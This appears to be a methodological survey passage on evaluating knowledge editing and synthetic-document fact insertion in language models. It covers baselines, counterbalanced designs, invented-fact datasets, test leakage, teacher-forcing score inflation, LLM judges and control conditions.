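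A model that has read nothing about these events can judge them only by what usually happens. Planes with landing-gear trouble nearly always land safely, and few projects cost 500 billion dollars. The unedited models favored many of the false versions, and Slocum and colleagues found the same with their own claims. Both teams attribute this to having chosen surprising events, which fits the pairs well. A direct test would use ordinary events. If the explanation is right, an unedited model should favor the true version when it describes a routine landing and the false one describes a crash.

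Wang and colleagues report that the unedited model refused to answer about half of the open questions about recent events, because it treated the events as falling after its cutoff, while the edited model refused only about a fifth. They scored only the replies that gave an answer, so the scores before and after the edit cover different sets of replies. Neither score reflects the fall in refusals, which the edit presumably caused.

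### Training two copies on opposite claims

A counterbalanced design controls for a model's tendency to favour one answer before training. The researcher trains one copy of the model on the claim and another on a contrary claim, using documents matched in number, length and style, then asks both copies the same questions. Suppose the claim is that the plane landed safely, and the results are as follows.

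| Model | Picks the safe landing | Change from the unedited model |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 70% | |
| Copy trained on the safe landing | 90% | +20 points |
| Copy trained on the crash | 30% | −40 points |

The before-and-after gain is 90 − 70 = 20 points. It measures how much training on the claim changed this model's score, including any side effects of the training. No method could have gained more than 30 points, because the model already picked the safe landing 70% of the time.

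The difference between the copies is 90 − 30 = 60 points, which measures how much the answer depends on which claim the documents made. Both copies began with the same leaning and had the same kind of training, so these influences cancel if they affect both copies equally.

A little algebra shows what cancels. Let *b* be the unedited model's score, *g* the general effect of training on documents of this kind, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ the pushes from the claim and its contrary. Then

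first copy = *b* + *g* + *c*₁

second copy = *b* + *g* − *c*₂

gain = *g* + *c*₁

contrast = *c*₁ + *c*₂.

If *g* is 0, the claim contributed 20 points and its contrary 40, for a contrast of 60. If training in general made the model 10 points less likely to pick the safe landing, each contributed 30, and the contrast is still 60.

Those 60 points are the gap between the two copies, which can differ from the rise in the model's belief that the plane landed. If the first copy had stayed at 70% and the second had fallen to 10%, the gap would also be 60 points, although training on the claim would have had no visible effect. A study that uses this design should therefore report all three scores.

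The gains of 20 and 40 points also exaggerate how much easier the crash was to insert than the safe landing. Training on the safe landing multiplied its odds by about 3.9, from 7:3 to 9:1. Training on the crash multiplied its odds by about 5.4, from 3:7 to 7:3.

A study with many claims needs only two copies of the model. For each pair of opposite claims, the researcher tosses a coin to decide which version goes to the first copy, and gives the other version to the second. Both copies therefore learn a mixture of likely and unlikely claims. On a two-way choice, the unedited model's expected score is 50%, because the coin decides which answer counts as the inserted one. The drawback is that claims inserted together may affect each other.

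Existing studies already include several parts of this design. Wang and colleagues write a true universe context to match each false one. Putting the true contexts through the same document pipeline would provide the training data for the second copy. Slocum and colleagues inserted 20 true and 20 false claims into a single model to test whether a classifier could distinguish them using the model's internal states. That experiment controls for insertion itself, but its true and false claims concern different subjects. Counterbalancing would compare opposite versions of the same claim.

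### Invented authors and events

A model should have no prior knowledge of an invented subject. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used invented subjects to test unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. They had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, and trained models on all 4,000 pairs. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

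In a trial batch of 50 invented authors, generated from a plain prompt, most had birth years between 1970 and 1980, with a heavy concentration in 1975. Their book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". A model that always guessed 1975 would have done well on birth years without knowing any of them. Maini and colleagues therefore fixed details such as each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the titles from a list of real books.

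The final prompt requires a name that suits the author's birthplace, gender and year of birth, and book titles that suit the genre. A model that has never encountered the author may therefore still be able to guess a birthplace from the name or a genre from a title.

The models also scored above zero before training. Maini and colleagues used ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording reappears in the same order. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before training and 0.98 after it, and Phi-1.5, a smaller model, went from 0.44 to 0.87. Much of the baseline probably comes from repeating the question. One reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that ends the same sentence with "Romance" gets the fact wrong but still reproduces eight of the ten words.

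Counterbalancing suits invented subjects because neither version is true. One copy of the model can learn that Montenegro writes historical fiction and the other that she writes romance. If her name hints at either genre, the hint will raise one copy's score for the version it learned and lower the other's, so its effect will cancel out in the comparison. TOFU already includes false variants of its answers, which could serve as the contrary claims.

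Short questions with fixed answers also make it hard to tell whether a model has learned a fact or memorized a sentence. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) provides documents about fictional events, written like ordinary web pages, and questions about those events. Researchers can train on the documents and test with the questions, which helps them study memorization of facts separately from memorization of sentences. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also report difficulty making the fiction realistic.

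Gekhman and colleagues decided against fake facts and used real ones that the model had not learned. They argue that if both the subject and the answer are invented, the test covers only a small part of learning something new, because a model has usually learned about the subject already and lacks only a detail. If the subject is real but the answer is false, as in "Barack Obama was born in London", the model may have already learned the true answer, in which case the test measures replacement rather than learning.

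This argument can also be a reason not to use invented authors in an editing study. Such studies often test whether an edit can replace an old answer, and the model has no old answer about an invented author.

### Facts the model gets wrong

Testing on known errors, such as those collected in HalluEditBench, has the advantage that the inserted answer is true, so other things the model has correctly learned should support it, or at least not contradict it. But the model may have given the wrong answer because it learned a specific falsehood or because it learned nothing definite on the subject, and it is hard to tell which from the answer alone.

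Repeated sampling helps to distinguish a wrong belief from no belief. SliCK, the procedure of Gekhman and colleagues described earlier, grades facts as HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown, WeaklyKnown or Unknown according to how reliably the model gives the right answer across many prompts and samples. One of their Unknown questions asks where Benedict is. The right answer is Hubbard County, but the model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, which give little sign of a belief. If the model had answered "Louisiana" every time, there would have been a belief to overwrite, but SliCK would still have graded the fact as Unknown because it counts only right answers. An editing study should therefore also record how often the most common wrong answer appears. When the inserted claim is false, the researcher should grade both that claim and the true answer it replaces.

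Selecting facts by grade also changes what the facts are about. In the training data of Gekhman and colleagues, questions about which country something is in or was created in make up half of the HighlyKnown facts but only about 4% of the Unknown ones. Birthplaces and schools are much more common among the Unknown facts. A study that compared edits to known and unknown facts without correcting for this would partly be comparing facts about countries with facts about schools. Gekhman and colleagues built training sets for the four grades with the same number of facts from each relation.

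Prior knowledge also affects how quickly a model learns a fact. Gekhman and colleagues found that during fine-tuning, the model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than facts it already knew to some degree. When accuracy on held-out questions peaked, the model had learned most of the known facts in its training set but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. If two studies train for equally long, the one with more partly known facts may report higher edit success for that reason alone.

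The grades contain some errors. Gekhman and colleagues marked an answer right only if it matched the reference exactly. When they checked 100 answers marked wrong, 90 were wrong, 6 were correct but worded differently, and 4 were more general or more specific than the reference. When they used fewer than ten prompts, the Unknown group also contained more facts that the model could answer after fine-tuning.

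Showing the model a proposed answer and asking whether it is true takes less compute, but it worked less well in a preliminary comparison. When both methods classed the same share of facts as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more of the facts that this method had classed as unknown.

### How test facts leak

All of this assumes that the researcher knows roughly what the model has read, which is often doubtful.

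A model's stated cutoff is approximate, since its developer may use newer text in later stages of training. Some later events are also predictable. A model trained on text reporting that Saudi Arabia is the sole bidder for the 2034 World Cup can name the host without any later news. A dataset with a recent-sounding name may also contain facts that are not new to the model. As reported earlier, Llama2-7B answered 47% of the questions in WikiData-recent correctly before any edit.

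To check a cutoff, the researcher can test the unedited model on events from each month around the stated date. Surprising events work best, even though they spoiled the baseline in the experiments on false news. If the model answers that the Jeju Air plane crashed, its training data probably covered the crash, whereas an answer that it landed safely may be a guess.

Test sets also end up in training data. CounterFact has been public since 2022 and TOFU since 2024, so a newer model may have been trained on both. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* and *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* all print material about the false claim that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English. A model trained on these papers may rate the false answer as more likely before the edit, or it may recognise the question as part of a test. Even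 invented authors, like those in TOFU, may not be new to models trained after the dataset's release. The safest course is to write new facts after the model's release, keep them private until the experiment is over, and still test the unedited model on them.

Search tools are easier to deal with. To test what the edit did, the researcher should switch off search for both the edited and unedited models and check the logs for outside calls. If search is on, the unedited model can look up what happened at Muan. The edited model may do the same and abandon the inserted claim, or it may answer from its weights without searching. The score then depends on when each model searches and what it finds. A search for an invented author may find nothing, or it may find the dataset itself. Both models should also get the same information about today's date, because it may affect whether they treat an event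 as too recent to discuss.

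## How much of the score comes from guessing or from the scoring procedure?

Even when a test uses newly invented facts, it can overstate how well an edit worked. If a question offers four possible birthplaces for an invented novelist, a model with no information about the novelist will pick the inserted one about a quarter of the time by guessing. A lenient scoring rule may also accept answers that are clearly wrong.

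### The correction for guessing

Suppose an edited model picks the inserted answer on 55% of questions with four options. The usual correction assumes that the model either knows the answer or picks an option at random. If it knows a share *q* of the answers and each question has *k* options, it gets all of the known questions right and 1/*k* of the others:

*p* = *q* + (1 − *q*)/*k*.

Solving for *q* gives

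*q* = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*) = (0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.40.

Of 100 questions, the model would know 40 and guess on 60, and 15 of the guesses would be lucky.

This is the normalised gain from earlier, with 1/*k* in place of the unedited model's score. It is right only if the unedited model really scores 1/*k*. If the wording gives away enough answers for the unedited model to score 50%, the normalised gain is

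(0.55 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.10.

So the same 55% can mean 40% or 10%, and with 100 questions a gap of 5 points may be nothing but noise.

Correcting for guessing can also hide a real effect. When a question offers only the true answer and the false one that the edit inserts, an unedited model that knows the truth picks the false answer less often than a random guesser would. If it picks the false answer 5% of the time before the edit and 50% afterwards, the correction reduces the 50% to zero, even though the edit raised the score by 45 points.

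A baseline taken from another question format can also exaggerate the gain from editing. BAKE, a benchmark that tests whether a model can use an edited fact in reverse, contains open questions and a separate judgment test. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that BAKE's pre-editing score of zero on the judgment test was carried over from the open questions. A model can usually answer some judgment questions correctly by guessing, so the published gains on that test are upper bounds.

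### Cues in the wording

As mentioned earlier, the unedited models of Wang and colleagues beat 25% on MCQ Knowledge because the wording sometimes gave the inserted answer away.

One example is their false claim that a cake should bake at 450 degrees rather than 350. A question generated from it might ask how hot the oven should be to brown a cake quickly, and offer 300, 325, 375 and 450. A model that would otherwise answer 350 can't choose it, and "quickly" points to the highest number, so the model would get the question right without any edit.

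To look for such cues, researchers can show the unedited model the options without the question. If it still picks the inserted answer far more than 25% of the time, something about the options reveals that answer, perhaps its greater length or detail. If it beats 25% only when the question is included, the advantage comes from the question or from the model's existing knowledge of the subject. In both cases, the baseline to subtract is the unedited model's score on the full question. The test without the question mainly helps researchers identify what to rewrite.

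If the inserted answer is option A in 40% of the questions, a model that always picks A will score 40%. To correct for this, the researcher can shuffle the options, asking each question four times so that every option appears once in each position, and use the same orders for both models. Gu and colleagues checked their multiple-choice results across various option orders for this reason. In one version of their test, they also offered "uncertain" as a third option beside the old and new answers. A model that favors neither answer can then pick "uncertain" instead of guessing, but the score also depends on how readily the model picks it, which an edit might change. Shuffling doesn't help if the wording of an option makes it easy to identify as the expected answer.

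Free-response questions give the model no options to choose from. Some guesses will still be right, but there are many more possible wrong answers. However, free responses are harder to score, because somebody has to decide which ones count as the inserted answer.

### Preferring an answer and producing it

CounterFact avoids that decision by comparing the probabilities of the new and old answers. An edit can pass this test by making "French" less likely, without making "English" more likely.

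Some studies report the size of the preference as a margin:

margin = log *P*(new answer) − log *P*(old answer).

Gu and colleagues calculated this margin between the new and old answers in edited models, using the unedited model's answer as the old one. It averaged 14.40 for AlphaEdit, 8.17 for RLEdit and 2.95 for UltraEdit. If they used natural logarithms, a margin of 8.17 means the new answer is about 3,500 times as probable as the old one. But the model edited with RLEdit did not reliably choose the new answer when they offered it both as options. The margin also doesn't measure how probable any other answer is.

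Scoring by probabilities instead of generated text can change which editor scores highest. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) scored the same edits by several rules. They edited GPT-J with 2,048 CounterFact records in batches of 16. They compared MEMIT, LoRA and two kinds of prompting, one that puts the whole batch of claims before the question and one that retrieves the four most similar claims. The table gives the percentages that passed.

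| Scoring rule | Unedited | MEMIT | LoRA | All claims in prompt | Retrieved claims in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The desired answer is more probable than the alternative | 61.4 | 86.6 | 68.8 | 79.4 | 80.0 |
| Share of the desired answer's tokens that the model ranks first | 9.5 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 39.1 | 36.5 |
| The desired answer appears in 20 generated tokens | 20.0 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 51.1 | 50.5 |

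MEMIT scores highest under the first rule, which is the standard one for CounterFact, and lowest of the four editing methods under the second. Subtracting the unedited model's score can't resolve this disagreement, because all the editors in a row share a baseline and their order stays the same.

The percentages measure more than edit success. Meng and colleagues found that unedited GPT-J preferred the false answer on only 16.3% of edit prompts, so a score of 61.4% probably also includes neighbour prompts, for which the old answer is the desired one. The disagreement between scoring rules might look different if results for each type of question were reported separately.

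The scoring procedure also affected results on other datasets in the study. On MQuAKE, a set of questions that require combining an edited fact with others, MEMIT barely beat the unedited model when Pohl and colleagues scored tokens (21.1% against 20.4%), but scored about three times as high as the unedited model when they searched the generated text (15.3% against 5.0%).

For a study of belief, generated text is usually the better main measure because it is what users see. The model's probabilities are still worth recording, since they can reveal a shift too small to change the answer.

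### Four parts of a scoring procedure

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the published success of editing methods comes from the scoring procedure. They divided the procedure into four parts and compared the usual choices in editing research, which they call "synthetic" evaluation, with those in ordinary question-answering tests, which they call WILD ("Without Intervention, Live Decoding").

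| Part | Synthetic | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The bare question | The question after a short instruction to answer it |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | The model continues from its own words |
| Truncation | Cut at the length of the expected answer | Stop at a full stop, a new line or the model's end marker |
| Metric | Share of tokens that match the expected answer | Another language model judges the answer right or wrong |

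Teacher forcing is originally a way to train models. Yang and colleagues found it in the evaluation code for ROME and IKE, and in EasyEdit, a toolkit that implements many editing methods. To use it in a test, the tester joins the question and the expected answer into one text. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the model then predicts all the answer tokens in a single pass, and none of its predictions affects the next one. (Some studies score specificity this way too.)

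*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) gives formal definitions. If *x* is the question, *y*\* the expected answer and *ŷ* the model's prediction, then with greedy decoding

teacher forcing: *ŷⱼ* = most probable token after *x*, *y*\*₁, …, *y*\*ⱼ₋₁

free generation: *ŷⱼ* = most probable token after *x*, *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ⱼ₋₁.

The only difference is whether the earlier words come from the answer key or from the model.

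### How the expected answer leaks

One of the questions Yang and colleagues compiled is who the photographer Grete Stern was married to. The answer is Horacio Coppola. For simplicity, we treat each name as one token, and we suppose that the edited model would write one of the following answers on its own.

| The model's own answer | Teacher forcing, cut after two words | Free generation, cut after two words | The full answer |
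|---|---|---|---|
| "Martin Weiss" | 1/2, if it predicts "Coppola" after "Horacio" | 0/2 | Wrong |
| "Horacio Silva, a painter" | 1/2 | 1/2 | Wrong |
| "Horacio Coppola, but she never married" | 2/2 | 2/2 | Contradicts itself |

In the first row, the model gets the first name wrong, but the tester gives it "Horacio" anyway. Many models might then predict "Coppola", because the two names occur together in text about photography. The model receives half credit even though neither word it produced on its own was right.

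In the second row, the model would generate "Horacio" unaided, so supplying the name makes no difference. The wrong husband gets half credit only because the scoring allows partial matches. The third row gets full marks because the output is cut after two words, which hides the contradiction. That cutoff depends on the length of the correct answer, which no user could supply.

Real tokenizers make the first problem worse by splitting names into pieces. After "Copp", there is little doubt about "ola".

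Yang and colleagues illustrate the leak with the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The expected answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad", but the edited model in their illustration would answer "Beyoncé is the writer". Under teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding tokens at each step, its five predictions are "Beyoncé", "Jean", "is", "Toby" and "Gad". It scores 3/5 because "Jean", "Toby" and "Gad" match the expected answer.

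With greedy decoding, feeding in the correct words can raise the score only when the answer is partly wrong. If the model ranks every token of the expected answer first under teacher forcing, it will also write that answer by itself, because it predicts each token from the same text in both cases. Counting only complete matches would therefore prevent this inflation of the score without slowing down the test. It would not fix the problem in the third row, which starts after the expected answer ends.

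### Edit success under WILD scoring

Yang and colleagues tested six methods: FT-M, MEND, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE. WISE stores edits in a side memory and sends each question to either that memory or the original weights. They edited Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, but left MEND out for Llama-3-8b because it does not work with that model. They started each edit from a fresh copy of the model so that edits could not interfere with one another.

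The study used 10,000 records each from ZsRE and CounterFact and built a third dataset, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. GPT-4 identified the subject of each question and reworded the question. For QAEdit, the study kept only the questions that the unedited model had failed, which left 12,715 for Llama-2-7b-chat, 10,213 for Mistral-7b and 10,467 for Llama-3-8b. It did not filter the other two datasets this way.

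The table gives averages over all methods and models, in percent.

| Dataset | Edit success, synthetic | Edit success, WILD | Generalization, synthetic | Generalization, WILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 77.9 | 35.1 |

(The paper's abstract compares 96.8% with 38.5%, which are the QAEdit averages for Llama-2-7b-chat alone.)

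GRACE and WISE lower the WILD averages considerably. On QAEdit they average about 7%, while the other four methods fall from 94% to 56%. That is still a big drop, but it means a little under half of the edits fail for those four methods, compared with nearly two thirds across all six.

WILD sometimes gives higher scores than synthetic scoring. When Yang and colleagues asked reworded CounterFact questions, ROME's score on Llama-3-8b rose from 42.2% under synthetic scoring to 49.1% under WILD, and MEMIT's from 51.6% to 55.7%. Perhaps the instruction made it clearer that the model should give an answer, or the judge accepted wordings that didn't match the answer key.

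The same study also made 1,000 edits one after another in the same model. Under WILD scoring on QAEdit, FT-M's edit success averaged 40.5% over the three models, and the other methods averaged about 3%. ROME and MEMIT also scored poorly under synthetic scoring, with no score above 12%.

### Changing one part at a time

Yang and colleagues changed parts of the procedure separately to find out which mattered, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table below arranges their results in steps from synthetic to WILD scoring, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

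| Change | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (synthetic) | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| Add the instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 | 80.5 |
| Let the model generate freely | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| Replace token matching with a judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 | 54.5 |
| Let the model stop by itself | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 34.4 |

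On this path, the instruction lowers the score by 17 points on average, free generation by 19, the judge by 7 and natural stopping by 20. By the argument above, the 19-point drop from free generation comes entirely from answers in which the model already had at least one token wrong.

The size of each step depends on the others, so teacher forcing does not add a fixed number of points to a score. Without the instruction, switching from teacher forcing to free generation lowers the average by 4 points, and then letting the model stop by itself lowers it by another 61. FT-M scores 20.2% in that version of the test and 52.8% with the instruction, presumably because the "Q:" and "A:" labels show the model that a short answer should follow.

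Adding an instruction also differs in kind from the other changes. It tests whether the edit works with a slightly different prompt, which is close to what generalization measures, but it doesn't stop the test from helping the model.

Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse of GRACE and WISE mainly to wrong text that follows a correct answer. This explanation fits WISE better than GRACE. WISE drops from 48.2% to 10.8% when it has to stop generating by itself. But with the instruction in the prompt, the judge accepted only 0.3% of GRACE's answers even when the tester cut them to the right length. GRACE's edit seems to be tied so closely to the original prompt that one added line stops it from taking effect.

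GRACE's failure also gives a rough idea of what an unedited model would score. If a GRACE edit rarely takes effect on a reworded question, the model's answers to such questions are nearly those of the unedited model. On reworded QAEdit questions, GRACE scored about 39% under synthetic scoring, averaged over the three models, and about 9% under WILD. Synthetic scoring would apparently give a model almost 40% on questions it had recently failed. The unedited model of Gu and colleagues likewise scored 45.74 with teacher forcing.

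Subtracting these baselines makes the contrast on QAEdit much smaller. Under synthetic scoring, the effect of the average edit would be about 95.6 − 39 = 57 points. Under WILD, GRACE scored 1.6% on the original questions, so the effect would be about 38.9 − 1.6 = 37 points. The estimated effect therefore falls by about 20 points, compared with 57 for the raw scores. This estimate is crude because both baselines come from a single method and one of them comes from reworded questions. Scoring the unedited models by both procedures would measure the baselines directly.

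### Right answers with wrong endings

The last row of the table combines two questions that a study of belief should keep separate, whether the model gave the inserted answer and whether it could then stop. Yang and colleagues give three examples of what edited models wrote after the expected answer. One model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Another answered "Mary Kom", which matched the answer key, then added an irrelevant sentence about boxing. The third, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

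Only the third ending casts doubt on the answer itself. Repeating Röntgen's name is a sign that the edit damaged the model's writing, which matters to a developer but is little evidence of which person the model treats as the prizewinner. A researcher can record the first answer, any later contradiction and any breakdown in the text separately. The stopping rule also needs care, because a rule that ends the answer at every full stop would cut "St. Louis" to "St."

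Teacher forcing is even less suitable for models that reason in writing before they answer, because the tester supplies the answer words and the model doesn't write the reasoning that would normally lead to them. *CRANE* (2026), a study of editing in reasoning models that also handle images, found cases of what it calls "Spurious Success", in which the edit succeeded under teacher forcing but the model's own reasoning contradicted it. Its main measure requires both the right answer and a written chain of reasoning that relies on the edited fact. That may be too strict for simple questions, such as where the Space Needle is, which people who know the answer usually answer without citing a source.

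Practice has begun to change. *EtCon* (2025) follows Yang and colleagues in letting the model write its complete answer before a judge grades it, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* treats free generation as a core measure. But comparison tables still contain many older scores obtained with teacher forcing, and readers can't make them comparable by subtracting a constant.

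### Matching words in generated text

The simplest way to score a free-text answer is to search it for the inserted answer, but this can give a false positive when the words appear for another reason. Pohl and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", with Rome as the expected answer. The model wrote about the Italian Parliament, then mentioned some sentences later that De Gasperi was born in Rome, and the search counted this as a success.

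To measure such errors, they had human raters judge the first answer in each of 200 examples. They chose 150 of these because an editor produced a match only in the second half of a 64-token reply, so the sample's overall error rate is not typical. The search rarely missed a correct answer once replies were at least 10 tokens long, but false successes began to increase beyond about 30 tokens. The editor that put retrieved claims in the prompt scored higher with longer replies, probably largely because of these accidental matches.

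The fix for short answers is therefore to keep the replies short or score only the first answer. Longer replies need a reader.

### Language models as judges

Most recent studies that score whole replies use a second language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, the expected answer and the reply, and labels the reply correct or incorrect. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. A judge can accept "the UK" for "United Kingdom" and discount an accidental mention of Rome, but it makes its own mistakes.

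Pohl and colleagues compared two language-model judges and a plain word search with their human raters, using replies of 24 tokens. Depending on the dataset, Mistral-7B agreed with the raters on 63% to 76% of replies, the word search on 88% to 92%, and Qwen2.5-32B on 90% to 96%. Both models are now old and a current one should do better, but a researcher still has to check it on the replies being scored.

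*Edit Recommendation* (2026), a study of how well language models anticipate users' requests for edits, shows a good way to check a judge's verdicts. A human annotator decided 50 cases that the judge had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, without seeing its verdicts. The annotator agreed with the judge on 93 of the 100.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Because the judge accepted exactly half of the cases, a person answering at random would agree with it half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this with the same formula as the correction for guessing:

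kappa = (0.93 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.86.

The judge voted three times on each case. The annotator agreed with the judge in 95% of the cases with unanimous votes and 50% of the four cases with split votes. Four cases are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but having a person check split votes is a precaution that takes little effort.

A single agreement figure can still hide the error that matters most, which is a judge that treats edited and unedited models differently. Let *t* be the true share of correct answers, *a* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

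judged score = *at* + *f*(1 − *t*).

Suppose the judge accepts correct answers at rate *a* and wrong answers at rate *f*. If these rates are the same for both models, the difference between the models' scores is the true effect multiplied by (*a* − *f*). With *a* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05, a true rise from 10% to 70% is measured as a rise from 14% to 68%. The judge's errors make the effect look slightly smaller, but they can't produce an effect where there is none.

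Now suppose both models answer 40% of the questions correctly, so the edit has not improved accuracy. The edited model tends to repeat the inserted answer somewhere in its replies, so the judge wrongly accepts 20% of its failures, but only 5% of the unedited model's. The judged scores are 50% and 41%, and the edit appears to have added 9 points. To catch this, the researcher has to compare the judge's ratings with human ratings separately for each model. As few as 100 human ratings per model may reveal a large difference in the judge's error rates.

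Blinding the judge reduces the risk. The prompt shouldn't reveal which model wrote the reply or that an edit took place, and the replies should go to the judge in random order, in the same format. Human raters should be blind to the same things. Blinding stops the judge from acting on a label, though damaged or repetitive text may still show which model was edited.

The judge's instructions also affect the score. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* uses DeepSeek V4 Flash, at temperature 0, to write a short rationale for each reply and then score it from 0 to 5. When in doubt, the judge must choose the lower score. If edited models write more muddled replies, this rule lowers their scores more than the unedited model's and shrinks the measured effect. The study also checked the judge's scores against human ratings.

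Another objection, from Gu and colleagues, is that common evaluation templates let the model write up to 512 tokens, while most expected answers in editing datasets are under five tokens long. They argue that judging texts of such unequal length introduces bias. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored edit success in three ways, and their results show how much the score can depend on the method. The first row of the table gives the unedited model's score, and the other rows give the gain over it, in points.

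| | Exact match, teacher forcing | Exact match, free generation | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited score | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| Gain with AlphaEdit | 50.4 | 59.9 | 50.4 |
| Gain with RLEdit | 47.9 | 54.4 | 24.9 |
| Gain with UltraEdit | 44.1 | 40.4 | 22.6 |

RLEdit scores nearly as high as AlphaEdit by exact match, but only half as high by the judge. Switching from exact match in free generation to the judge raised the unedited model's score by 16 points and lowered RLEdit's by 14. The judge probably accepted correct answers from the unedited model that were worded differently from the answer key, and rejected some of RLEdit's matches because of the text that followed them. Checking a sample of the replies that exact match and the judge scored differently would show whether the judge was right.

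Scoring is harder when an edit inserts a false claim, because the judge may draw on the fact that Darrieux's mother tongue was French and mark "English" as wrong. Pohl and colleagues told their judges to assume a setting in which the inserted answer was true. For open questions, Wang and colleagues ask the judge whether a reply fits the false claim or the true one better. It is safer to describe the two claims without saying which is true, and to randomise their order. The judge also needs a category for replies that fit neither, including refusals. Researchers can then test the judge on replies that people wrote to fit one claim or the other. If it recognises the true claim more often than the false one, it will underrate successful edits that insert false claims, especially the least plausible ones.

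## What should the edited model be compared with?

Careful scoring can show that the edited model answers differently from the unedited one, but not why. Fine-tuning a model to output "English" for Danielle Darrieux involves running a training program, changes a great many weights, makes "English" more probable in general, and associates it with one actress. Only the last of these could amount to a belief about Darrieux. To find out which of them changed the answers, researchers need control conditions that keep some and leave out others.

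### Four controls and the cause each one isolates

| Control condition | What the researcher does | What it shares with the edit | What it means if the same change appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-edit rerun | Saves, reloads and tests the model without changing any weights | The testing pipeline | The software or random sampling produced the change |
| Unrelated text | Trains the model on an equal amount of text about something else | Training as such | Any training of this kind would have done it |
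| Random weight changes | Adds random numbers to the same weights, equal in size to the edit | The amount of disturbance | Disturbing the weights this much is enough |
| Shuffled answers | Runs the same procedure, but trains each fact towards another fact's answer | The procedure, the prompts and the answer words | The pairing of subject and answer did not matter |

The no-edit rerun is the easiest control. With greedy decoding, it should reproduce the baseline exactly, so any difference points to a fault, such as reloading the weights at lower precision.

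A control model trained on unrelated text has to be trained for the same number of steps as the edited model, on text of the same length and format. Otherwise, a difference between the two models may come from one of these factors instead of the content of the edit. If the edit used 40,000 invented news articles and encyclopedia entries, 40,000 chat transcripts are a poor match because their format is different.

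Random weight changes should match the size of the edit in each matrix, not only in total. Size is usually measured by the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025), MEMIT and AlphaEdit changed one matrix in each of layers 4 to 8 of Llama3-8B. Over thousands of edits, the norms of these matrices grew to more than ten times their original value under MEMIT and about twice under AlphaEdit, while the matrices in earlier and later layers stayed the same. Noise of the same total size spread over the whole network would change each edited matrix much less.

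Even then, noise can do less harm than an edit of the same size for reasons that have nothing to do with facts. ROME targets the internal state that represents a particular subject, while a random change has no particular direction and may largely miss the states that the model uses.

With shuffled answers, the procedure might train the model to complete the Darrieux prompt with "Rome", the answer from an edit about a landmark. Researchers need to check that no fact gets its own answer back, which is easy to overlook when many edits share the answer "English". Shuffling across different relations produces nonsensical claims, which may harm a model more than ordinary false ones. Shuffling answers only among the mother-tongue edits would avoid this.

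Suppose that 1,000 edits raise the error rate on control facts by 12 points, and the controls give these results:

| Condition | Rise in errors on control facts (points) |
|---|---|
| No-edit rerun | 0 |
| Random weight changes | 2 |
| Unrelated text | 5 |
| Shuffled answers | 11 |
| Real edits | 12 |

A researcher who ran only the random changes would correctly attribute 10 points of damage to something about editing. But it would be wrong to conclude that the new facts had confused the model, because 11 of the 12 points appear even when each subject gets the wrong answer. The controls overlap, since training on unrelated text also disturbs the weights, so their rises don't add up to a total. The researcher should subtract each control separately from the result for the real edits.

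A model trained on shuffled answers can also serve as a control for the edited facts themselves. If it still calls Darrieux an English speaker more often than the unedited model does, the training has made the word "English" more probable whatever the subject. To test for role-play, the researcher can instead tell the unedited model to pretend the claim is true.

### Rival methods rank editors

Most editing papers compare their method with others, such as plain fine-tuning or prompting. These comparisons help people choose an editing method. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, ROME and plain fine-tuning both had perfect edit success, but only ROME left neighbouring facts almost untouched.

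The comparison does not show why either model gave the new answer, because both methods received the inserted claim. If both only linked Darrieux's name to the word "English", both would score well and the ranking would be the same. Rival methods also differ in many ways, including which weights they change, by how much, and how carefully researchers tuned their settings, so the reason for the ranking may also be unclear.

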